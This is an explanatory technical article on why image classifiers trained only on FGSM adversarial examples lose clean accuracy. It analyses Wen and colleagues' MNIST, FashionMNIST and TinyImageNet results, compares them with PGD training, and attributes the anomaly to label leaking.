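# Why networks trained only on adversarial examples lose accuracy on clean images, and what recovers it

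## What it means to train only on adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A neural network classifier has many adjustable parameters, which are set by training. Training runs labelled images through the network, computes a loss that is lower when the network gives the true label a higher probability, and adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. Networks trained this way classify ordinary images well but fail on adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately computed changes that a person may not notice. Adversarial training, a common defence, includes adversarial examples with their correct labels in the training data.

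In adversarial-only training, every image in every batch (the group of images used for one update of the parameters) is perturbed. Some other forms of adversarial training also include unmodified images. Networks trained only on adversarial examples can be much less accurate on unmodified images than networks trained only on unmodified images. Wen, Rios and Itti (2020), in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples*, measured a drop in accuracy of about 3 percentage points on MNIST, 24 on FashionMNIST and 46 on TinyImageNet.

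MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. FashionMNIST has the same image format, training and test sizes, and number of classes, but shows clothes, shoes and bags. TinyImageNet, a subset of the very large photograph collection ImageNet, is much harder. It has 100,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 200 classes, in colour at 64 by 64 pixels. Much of the related research uses CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

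### Attacks and budgets

A clean image is an unmodified image from the dataset. An adversarial example is a clean image plus a small perturbation computed to raise the network's loss on the true label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) counts any image the attack procedure returns as adversarial, even if the network classifies it correctly. This definition is convenient here because adversarial training aims to make the network classify such images correctly.

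The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attack may make to any one pixel. Some authors give it on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, others in steps of 1/255, because an ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels. A budget of "8" in one paper is therefore 0.031 in another. A budget of 0.3, which Wen and colleagues used, is about 76 of those steps, enough to turn a black pixel dark grey. All the images within the budget of a given clean image form its perturbation ball. (With a per-pixel limit the shape is really a cube, with the clean image at its centre.)

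Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack in wide use, the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the clean image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full ε. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that values outside the valid range then need to be clipped.

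One step is easy to do by hand for a linear classifier of four-pixel images. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results, and subtracts 1 to get a score. It outputs "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" if it is negative. The image below belongs to class A, and the budget is 0.1.

| Pixel | Weight | Clean value | FGSM step | Perturbed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
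| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 |

The clean score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.7, so the classifier is right. FGSM raises the loss by lowering the score, so it darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. The new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.1, and the classifier now predicts class B. Under the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.74.

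The score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 8). Goodfellow and colleagues explain that tiny changes do so much damage because this sum grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each adds to the change in the score. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after an FGSM step with a budget of 0.25.

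For a linear classifier FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss further. A deep network is not linear. Its gradient changes as the pixels move, and one long stride in the initial direction may miss the worst point in the ball. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short strides and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

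Here η is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its clean value back to the edge of the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their method around PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On MNIST they started from a random point in the ball and took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) defines adversarial accuracy as the share it classifies correctly after an adversary has perturbed them. This figure depends on the attack and the perturbation budget, and means little unless both are stated. For example, one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM but 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, with the same budget of 8/255.

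### Three things a network can minimise

Ordinary, clean-only training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on clean images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Mixed training averages over clean images and adversarial examples together. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote it as a weighted sum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x_{adv}, y)\big]$$

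with x_adv from FGSM. They set α to 0.5, found that it worked and did not explore other values.

Adversarial-only training minimises the loss at the worst point of each ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The objective is called min-max because the attacker maximizes the loss in the inner problem and the trainer minimizes that maximum in the outer one. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice trainers approximate it with FGSM or PGD. With FGSM, the objective becomes the weighted sum with α set to zero.

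In *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland (2015) trained networks only on adversarial examples, mainly to stop them from memorising the training set (regularisation) rather than for security. Training on perturbed digits alone cut the error on clean MNIST test images from 1.40% to 0.78%.

A month later, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, formulated the practice as a min-max problem. For every image in a batch, their algorithm computes a damaging perturbation, builds a "pseudo-sample" from it, and updates the network on the pseudo-samples only. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 99.34%, against 99.12% after normal training of the same architecture. With dropout (another regulariser) in both networks, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.4%, against 88.1% after normal training. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding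 Adversarial Training*, derived nearly the same algorithm from robust optimisation theory, and they state that it never updates the parameters on the original training data.

When Kurakin and colleagues scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet, they replaced half of each minibatch, 16 images out of 32, with adversarial examples. They noted that Huang's group had replaced the entire minibatch. Replacing half worked better for Kurakin's networks, which relied on batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations with statistics from the training images.

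In 2017, Mądry and colleagues returned to training only on adversarial examples, which they generated with PGD instead of a single-step attack. Their network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean MNIST images, compared with 99.2% for the same network trained only on clean images. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-10, where the figures were 87.3% and 95.2%.

### Why anyone leaves the clean images out

Clean images are left out mainly because the formula has no separate term for them. Mądry and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem from optimisation. Under certain smoothness conditions, it implies that one can lower a worst-case loss by finding the worst case and following the ordinary gradient there. They therefore replace each training image with its adversarial version and train as usual. They acknowledge that their networks do not meet the conditions exactly, but the worst-case loss still fell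 steadily.

The other reason to train only on adversarial examples is to save computation, though the saving isn't always large. Wen and colleagues recommend adversarial-only training for people with limited computing power who care most about robustness, and training on both kinds of image for those with computing power to spare. An FGSM update already needs two passes through the network, one on the clean image to get the gradient and one on the perturbed image to train. Shaham and colleagues expected training time to double for that reason, and Nøkland put the extra time at roughly 70%. Training on the clean image too adds at most a third pass. With 40-step PGD, it raises the total from 41 passes to 42. The half-and-half batches of Kurakin and colleagues take less computation than adversarial-only batches of the same size, because only half the images need an attack.

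### The clean image is inside the ball

It would be natural to suppose that a network does badly on clean images simply because it never trained on any. The min-max objective does not let the matter rest there. A perturbation of zero is within every budget, so the clean image is one of the points over which the inner maximum runs, and therefore

$$L(\theta, x, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

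for every image and every setting of the parameters. If training pushes the right-hand side close to zero, the left-hand side has to follow. The loss does not even have to get very close. With the standard cross-entropy loss, any value below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the network's answer is correct. A network that solved the min-max problem perfectly would classify every clean training image correctly without ever having trained on one.

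Readers can use the same inequality to check published results. If a network's adversarial accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy on the same images, the attack cannot have found the worst point in every ball, because the network misclassified some clean images but classified their adversarial versions correctly.

A perfect solution may not exist, because no classifier can be right throughout two overlapping balls around images of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a perfect classifier exists when images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart. It labels every point with the class of the nearest image. A perturbation moves an image by at most ε, so by the triangle inequality the perturbed image is still at least ε from every image of another class.

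They then measured the smallest gap between classes in real training sets, defining distance as the largest difference at any pixel. The gap was 0.737 for MNIST, 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and 0.180 for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images. These gaps are more than large enough for the budgets researchers usually use for each dataset. But a budget of 0.3 requires a gap of 0.6, which only MNIST has.

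Yang and colleagues did not measure FashionMNIST or TinyImageNet. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on cheaper image classification, reports that TinyImageNet images of different classes are typically some non-zero distance apart, and that a check of 40,000 training images found only 4 duplicates with conflicting labels. The guarantee needs a distance of 0.6 at the budget Wen and colleagues used, so it probably fails on TinyImageNet. Still, overlapping balls do not force an error on either clean image, because a classifier can draw its boundary between the two centres and misclassify only some of the points around them. Overlap alone therefore does not explain a drop of 46 points.

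Part of the loss in clean accuracy may come from using FGSM to approximate the inner maximum. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, so before clipping, its examples sit at the corners of the cube, far from the clean image at the centre. This is harmless for the four-pixel classifier above, because the corner FGSM picks is the worst point in the cube, and a classifier that gets it right also gets every other point right. A deep network can classify that corner correctly and still misclassify the clean image.

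### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

A network trained only on adversarial examples can have low accuracy on clean test images for two reasons. It may fit the perturbed copies of its training images but misclassify the clean originals, or it may classify those originals correctly but fail to generalise to new images. Measuring clean accuracy on the training set distinguishes the two. The inequality above applies only to the first, because it compares losses on the same image.

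The CIFAR-10 gap is a failure to generalise. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that the adversarially trained network classifies 100% of the training images correctly, both clean and perturbed, but only 87.3% of clean test images. The paper argues from this that the network was expressive enough for both tasks. It also argues that the two goals do not conflict in principle, since perturbations this small do not change what an image shows.

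Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD failed to fit the data at all and gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks became accurate classifiers when trained only on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by a little under one point. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that it raised training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error. Neither failure occurred in Nøkland's MNIST experiments, where error on the clean training digits fell to zero and test error improved.

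Wen and colleagues report accuracy only on test images for their three datasets. Their figures alone don't show whether the TinyImageNet network failed only on new photographs or also on the clean originals of the images it trained on.

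## The measured drop on MNIST, FashionMNIST and TinyImageNet

Wen and colleagues designed their experiment to test their modified network, the Beneficial Perturbation Network. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary network with the same architecture and normal biases. The drops of 3, 24 and 46 percentage points were measured on this ordinary network.

On MNIST and FashionMNIST the ordinary network was LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns, then passes the results to a few fully connected layers that classify the image. On TinyImageNet the ordinary network was ResNet-18, a much deeper convolutional network. The researchers added three fully connected layers with 1,028 hidden units to it.

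They trained the ordinary network in three ways on each dataset: on clean images only, on adversarial examples only, and on both. They tested each network on clean test images and on FGSM versions of those images with a budget of 0.3. The attack was white-box, meaning the attacker knows the parameters of the network being tested and uses them to compute each perturbation.

| Training images | Test images | MNIST (LeNet) | FashionMNIST (LeNet) | TinyImageNet (ResNet-18) |
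|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Clean | 99.01% | 89.17% | 64.30% |
| Clean only | FGSM, 0.3 | 18.08% | 11.87% | 1.45% |
| Adversarial only | Clean | 95.54% | 65.64% | 18.67% |
| Adversarial only | FGSM, 0.3 | 99.01% | 91.49% | 68.52% |
| Clean and adversarial | Clean | 99.09% | 89.49% | 66.56% |
| Clean and adversarial | FGSM, 0.3 | 97.01% | 94.98% | 85.75% |

Clean accuracy drops by 3.47 points on MNIST, 23.53 on FashionMNIST and 45.63 on TinyImageNet (the first row minus the third). Each dataset has 10,000 test images, so the drops equal 347, 2,353 and 4,563 additional mistakes.

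The drop in percentage points grows with the difficulty of the dataset, but the relative increase in error rate shrinks. Adversarial-only training multiplied the error rate on clean images by 4.5 on MNIST (from 0.99% to 4.46%), by 3.2 on FashionMNIST and by 2.3 on TinyImageNet. Reading much into either trend would be risky, because the network changes along with the dataset. The TinyImageNet network is deeper, classifies images into 200 classes instead of ten, and normally contains batch normalisation layers, which the classical LeNet lacks.

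The TinyImageNet network did learn something about clean photographs. It scored 18.67% on them without training on any, while guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%. Wen and colleagues attribute this partial success to training on adversarial examples, which they think indirectly teaches the network some representation of clean images. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the lack of clean images in the training data.

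After training on both clean and adversarial images, clean accuracy was slightly higher on all three datasets than after training on clean images alone. With a single set of parameters, the same ResNet-18 architecture correctly classified 66.56% of clean photographs and 85.75% of attacked ones. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain the 18.67% clean accuracy after adversarial-only training, at least for this attack.

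### Better on attacked images than on clean ones

A network is normally more accurate on clean images than on attacked ones, and its accuracy falls further as the attack gets stronger. For example, at a budget of 0.3, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD scored 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts.

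After training only on FGSM adversarial examples, the ordinary network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones for all three datasets. The table below shows adversarial accuracy minus clean accuracy, so a positive number means the network did better on attacked images.

| Training images | MNIST | FashionMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −80.93 | −77.30 | −62.85 |
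| Adversarial only | +3.47 | +25.85 | +49.85 |
| Clean and adversarial | −2.08 | +5.49 | +19.19 |

On TinyImageNet, the network misclassified 81% of the clean images but only 31% of the same images after the FGSM attack. The gap is 49.85 points, so the network classified at least 4,985 of the 10,000 images incorrectly when they were clean and correctly after the attack.

The 68.52% is therefore not a useful measure of robustness. Every ball contains its clean image, so the network can be right throughout the ball for at most 18.67% of the photographs.

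On FashionMNIST and TinyImageNet, the adversarial-only networks also classified attacked images more accurately than the clean-only networks classified clean ones. This is surprising because FGSM is supposed to make images harder to classify. The accuracies were 91.49% and 89.17% on FashionMNIST, and 68.52% and 64.30% on TinyImageNet.

Adding clean images to the training set restored clean accuracy, but the network trained on both kinds of image was still more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones for FashionMNIST and TinyImageNet. Its adversarial accuracy on TinyImageNet was 17 points higher than that of the network trained only on adversarial images. A network with normal clean accuracy can therefore still benefit from the perturbations.

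Some scoring methods would have hidden the anomaly, because adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy if it counts only images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018), for example, counts successful attacks only among test images that the network classifies correctly when clean, so it gives no credit for images that the network gets right only after the attack.

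Mądry and colleagues had already found in 2017 that networks trained with large FGSM perturbations did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. Their experiments included MNIST at a budget of 0.3. They attributed the result to label leaking, in which the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation. They described the poor clean accuracy as a general observation, and the drop that Wen and colleagues measured on MNIST agrees with it.

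### Sampling error and repeated runs

A test set is a sample, and another 10,000 images would have given slightly different accuracies. If a network's true accuracy is p and the test set has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is √(0.9554 × 0.0446 / 10,000), or about 0.21 points, for the 95.54% on MNIST and 0.10 points for the 99.01%. The standard error of their difference is 0.23 points, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, since the measurements are independent. The same calculation for each dataset gives the following.

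| Dataset | Drop | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.47 | 0.23 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 23.53 | 0.57 | 22.4 to 24.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 45.63 | 0.62 | 44.4 to 46.8 |

These intervals are probably a little too wide. Both networks are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same difficult ones, so the difference in their accuracy varies less than the formula assumes. Either way, the choice of test images can't explain any of the three drops.

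Networks trained on both clean and adversarial images were more accurate than those trained only on clean images, but the sampling of test images could explain the gains on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Those gains were 0.08 and 0.32 points, both smaller than their standard errors (0.14 and 0.44). The gain of 2.26 points on TinyImageNet, with a standard error of 0.67, is larger than sampling would easily produce.

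Sampling error does not include the variation between training runs. Training starts from random parameters and processes the images in a random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Wen and colleagues report one figure for each combination of network, dataset and training method, without a measure of spread or any mention of repeated runs.

Their paper contains a hint of the variation. In a separate table of attacks, the ordinary network trained on clean images scores 17.53% against FGSM on MNIST and 1.29% on TinyImageNet. The main results give 18.08% and 1.45%, although both tables describe the same training, attack and budget. Plain FGSM involves no randomness, so the same network should get the same score each time on the same images. The most likely explanation is a second training run, though a small difference in the settings would also explain the gap.

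Run-to-run variation was small in related experiments. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports standard deviations in clean accuracy on MNIST of 0.01 points across three runs of clean-only training and 0.04 points across three runs of PGD training. The largest standard deviation for any training method in that comparison was 0.36 points, about a tenth of the MNIST drop. Networks trained with FGSM at a large budget may vary more. A standard deviation of one point would make the MNIST drop look uncertain, but the other two drops would still be clear with variation many times larger.

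Probably few others have repeated the experiment. In January 2026, the laboratory's publication page still listed the study (Wen and Itti, 2020, *Beneficial Perturbations Network for Defending Adversarial Examples*) as a preprint, with four citations.

### How large a budget of 0.3 is

A budget of 0.3 (about 76/255) is almost ten times the 8/255 that many studies use for colour photographs. Mądry and colleagues used the larger budget only for MNIST, but Wen and colleagues used it for all three datasets.

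MNIST digits stay legible under such a large budget because they are nearly white on a nearly black background. If an attacker darkens the white pixels by 0.3 and brightens the black ones by 0.3, a contrast of 0.4 remains. But if all of an image's pixel values lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the same budget lets the attacker set every pixel to 0.5, which leaves a uniform grey square that no classifier can label better than by guessing.

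Mądry and colleagues made a similar argument against a result from Shaham and colleagues, who had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, measured with FGSM alone. Any attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image grey, so the result only showed that FGSM had failed to find the damaging perturbations. The 85.75% on TinyImageNet at a budget of 0.3 is suspect for the same reason, since many photographs contain large areas of moderate contrast.

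Wen and colleagues acknowledge in their supplementary material that a budget of 0.3 is "very high noise" that makes FashionMNIST images difficult to classify even for people, and that a program could easily detect perturbations of that size. They recommend budgets of 0.15 or less, but even 0.15 is nearly five times 8/255.

Their supplement plots accuracy at other budgets, but only for the Beneficial Perturbation Network after clean-only training. They did not vary the budget for the ordinary network trained on adversarial examples, so their results don't show how much the drop of 45.63 points on TinyImageNet would shrink at a more usual budget.

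All these comparisons assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1, which the paper does not specify. Many training programs first normalise the images by subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. If the attack works on normalised values and the standard deviation is 0.25, for example, a budget of 0.3 would equal 0.075 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 19/255. By contrast, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of attacks on FashionMNIST, specifies a 0 to 1 scale with no further normalisation.

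The indirect evidence favours the 0 to 1 scale. A perturbation of 76/255 could make clothes difficult for people to recognise, but one of 19/255 hardly would. The PGD settings that Wen and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper (a budget of 0.3, 40 steps of 0.01 and a random start) also match those Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST.

### Gaps in the description of the training

The captions give a budget of 0.3 for the adversarial examples in the test. Training presumably used the same value, but the paper does not confirm this or specify whether the training perturbations were fresh at each step. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new perturbation against the current network every time it uses an image. Perturbing the whole training set once and training on the saved result takes less computation, but it wouldn't approximate the min-max objective because the perturbations would soon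 be out of date.

The test results suggest that the researchers computed new perturbations during training. They attacked each finished network with perturbations made for it, and the MNIST network still classified 99.01% of the attacked digits correctly. A network trained on one fixed set of perturbations would probably have done worse against new ones. This is an inference, so anyone repeating the experiment can't be sure of the method.

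Wen and colleagues also don't specify which label the attack used in their experiments. FGSM normally uses the true label, but their explanation of adversarial attacks describes perturbations computed from a wrong class, such as a change that pushes a 1 towards the class "2". A perturbation computed from the true label carries information about that label, so the choice of label could affect the explanation for why the network did better on attacked images.

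Wen and colleagues also do not say how long they trained the ordinary network. They trained their modified ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on the same dataset for 110 epochs. They also varied the training images by random cropping and mirroring, which Wen and colleagues do not mention.

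The comparison between adversarial-only and mixed training may not be fair. When Wen and colleagues discuss the computation required, they describe adversarial training with one adversarial example for each clean image. If the mixed training followed that scheme for the same number of epochs, the network processed twice as many images as in adversarial-only training. Some of its advantage, perhaps including its higher adversarial accuracy on TinyImageNet, could then come from the extra training rather than from the clean images themselves. Extra training is unlikely to explain the whole recovery in clean accuracy from 18.67% to 66.56%, but the experiment can't rule out that it contributed.

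Wen and colleagues did not run PGD against the ordinary network after either form of adversarial training, which is the most serious omission for judging robustness. They did run it against the ordinary network trained on clean images, and its accuracy fell to 2.18% on MNIST and 0.00% on TinyImageNet.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a ResNet on FashionMNIST with FGSM examples, then attacked it in several ways at a budget of 25/255. It classified 85% of images correctly against FGSM but 0% against the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start and took 29 steps at this budget. The ResNet's clean accuracy was 93%, the same as after normal training, so measuring clean accuracy alone would not have shown this weakness.

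Clean accuracy on the training images is also missing. This would have been one of the easiest gaps to fill, since measuring it requires no new training and no attack.

### Clean accuracy after training against PGD

If the absence of clean images were enough to cause the drops that Wen and colleagues measured, networks trained only on PGD examples should lose a similar amount of accuracy. The table lists the closest available results beside those for FGSM.

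| Dataset | Study | Network | Attack in training | Clean accuracy after clean-only training | Clean accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Wen and colleagues | LeNet | FGSM, 0.3 | 99.01% | 95.54% |
| MNIST | Mądry and colleagues | Small convolutional network | PGD, 0.3 | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| FashionMNIST | Wen and colleagues | LeNet | FGSM, 0.3 | 89.17% | 65.64% |
| FashionMNIST | Song and colleagues | ResNet | BIM, probably with clean images | 93% | 91–92% |
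| TinyImageNet | Wen and colleagues | ResNet-18 | FGSM, 0.3 | 64.30% | 18.67% |
| TinyImageNet | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD, 8/255 | Not reported | 46.32% |

MNIST offers the fairest comparison between PGD and FGSM because the budget is the same. Clean accuracy dropped 0.4 points with PGD and 3.47 points with FGSM. The three-run comparison from 2026, which used the same network design as Mądry and colleagues, also found a small drop with PGD, of 0.65 points. Clean accuracy was 99.36% after clean-only training and 98.71% after full PGD training.

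These PGD-trained networks were trained without any clean digits, yet they lost well under a point of accuracy, so the lack of clean images can't by itself explain a drop of 3.47 points. The networks differ in size as well as in the attack used to train them. Mądry and colleagues used one with 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers, which is larger than the classical LeNet. They found that capacity matters a great deal in adversarial training, so network size may explain part of the difference.

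FashionMNIST has no equally close match. Song and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 92% for their BIM-trained ResNet at an attack budget of 8/255 and 91% at 25/255, compared with 93% after normal training. They therefore found a loss of one or two points, while Wen and colleagues measured a loss of 23.53. But Song and colleagues describe adversarial training as including adversarial examples in the training set, which suggests that the clean images stayed in. Their larger budget is also only about a third of 0.3.

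Stutz and colleagues attacked FashionMNIST with PGD at a more suitable budget, 0.3 on a stated scale of 0 to 1, and averaged their results over five networks with different random starting parameters. This removes two of the doubts about the experiment by Wen and colleagues. For their main results, however, they trained on half clean and half adversarial images, so they don't provide a baseline for adversarial-only training either. A proper FashionMNIST baseline would compare a network trained only on PGD examples at 0.3 with one trained only on clean images.

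For TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 only on adversarial examples, generated with ten-step PGD and paired with their true labels. Clean accuracy averaged 46.32% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, gives the same figure, so the two papers probably report the same runs.

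That is 27.65 points more than Wen and colleagues obtained with the same basic architecture. PGD-trained networks are also more accurate on clean photographs than on adversarial ones on this dataset, as is normal. This network's accuracy was 46.32% on clean photographs, 21.75% against ten-step PGD, and 17.07% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, reached 47.79% on clean photographs and 23.97% against ten-step PGD. Given these figures, an adversarial accuracy of 68.52% at almost ten times the perturbation budget is not credible evidence of robustness.

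Wang and colleagues give no clean-only accuracy for their training settings, so the drop can't be calculated from their results alone. Using the 64.30% from Wen and colleagues gives a drop of about 18 points, but this is only a rough guide because the length of training and the treatment of the images differ. Wang and colleagues also kept the version of each network that did best against PGD during training, which may not be the version with the best clean accuracy.

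A drop of that size would still be substantial, and it would be consistent with other work. Wang, Liu and colleagues note that adversarial training without additional data still typically lowers clean accuracy by more than 10%. PGD training on TinyImageNet thus seems to lower clean accuracy, but by well under 45.63 points. The remaining difference can't be divided between the weaker attack and the larger budget, because both changed at once on this dataset.

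## How a network learns to read the label from the perturbation

A network that classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones must be using information from the attack. Kurakin and colleagues observed this accuracy gap on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, and a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to read that label from the perturbation instead of the picture. Clean images have no perturbation, so this ability doesn't help the network classify them.

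### Label leaking on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a deep convolutional network, on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. In one run the adversarial half came from FGSM. In another it came from a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label. This attack finds the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, y_LL, and moves every pixel in the direction that makes that class more likely:

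$$x_{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

They then tested each network with the same attack it had met in training.

| Attack in training and test | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

With perturbations of up to 8/255, FGSM raised the FGSM-trained network's accuracy by 12 points. The attack that doesn't use the true label lowered the other network's accuracy by 4 points, which is the intended effect of an attack.

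Kurakin and colleagues believe that a one-step attack using the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to recognise. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. They say the label has leaked for a given image if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

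They also compared several one-step attacks as training methods. The table shows results for six of them and for an ordinary network. They tested every network against FGSM with the true label.

| Attack in training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| FGSM (true label) | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM with the predicted class | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Step that makes the prediction less certain | 76.4% | 59.5% |
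| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 35.0% |

The FGSM-trained network had the highest accuracy on attacked images and the lowest on clean ones, at least 1.4 points below the others in the table. With 50,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the gap. Leaking may therefore reduce clean accuracy somewhat even when half of every batch is clean.

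A network trained on perturbations computed from the predicted class instead of the true label was barely better against FGSM than the ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues recommend steps towards a random or least likely class, which gave good accuracy on both clean and adversarial images.

### Applying their test to the other datasets

Kurakin and colleagues divide adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy. They treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the attack is defective, since the perturbation would then be making images easier to classify. Their FGSM-trained network had a ratio of 1.16 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

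The ratio is 1.04 on MNIST, 1.39 on FashionMNIST and 3.67 on TinyImageNet for the ordinary networks that Wen and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples. For those trained on both clean and adversarial images, it is 0.98, 1.06 and 1.29. By this test, FGSM was a defective attack on both FashionMNIST networks and both TinyImageNet networks.

Wen and colleagues do not discuss why accuracy was higher under attack. Label leaking is the obvious explanation, but it is an inference from their figures. The ratio alone can't prove it, because a network might also do badly on clean images because it has adapted to heavily perturbed ones, whether or not the perturbations reveal the label.

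The mixed-training results on TinyImageNet are better evidence that the attack used the true label. The network classified 66.56% of clean images correctly, but 85.75% of attacked ones. If the attack had used only the photograph and the network's own prediction, anyone could get the higher accuracy by attacking clean photographs before classifying them, without knowing any labels. It is much more likely that the extra accuracy came from true labels used in the attack.

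The case is weaker for MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked most at a budget of 0.3, but only 79 labels in 10,000 test images. It still made more errors on attacked digits than on clean ones. However, that network had also trained on clean digits. The adversarial-only network in the later study misclassified at least 347 clean digits that it classified correctly after the attack, so leaking may well have been more common there.

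### Perturbations frozen from a linear model

A linear classifier shows how the label gets into the perturbation. Write the label y as +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and let the classifier's score be w·x + b, with a positive score for class A. The gradient of the logistic loss is then a positive number times −y·w, and the sign of that number doesn't matter to FGSM beyond its being positive. The perturbation is

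$$\delta = -\varepsilon \, y \, \text{sign}(w)$$

This formula doesn't depend on the image, so every image of class A gets the same perturbation and every image of class B gets the opposite one.

Suppose someone perturbs a whole training set this way, freezes the result, and trains a new linear classifier with weights v on it, using the correct labels. The new classifier's score on a perturbed image is

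$$v \cdot (x + \delta) + b = v \cdot x + b - \varepsilon \, y \, v \cdot \text{sign}(w)$$

If v is −sign(w), the last term becomes ε·y·d, where d is the number of pixels. This term always has the same sign as the true label. For an MNIST image and a budget of 0.3, it equals ±235, so it can easily outweigh the digit's contribution.

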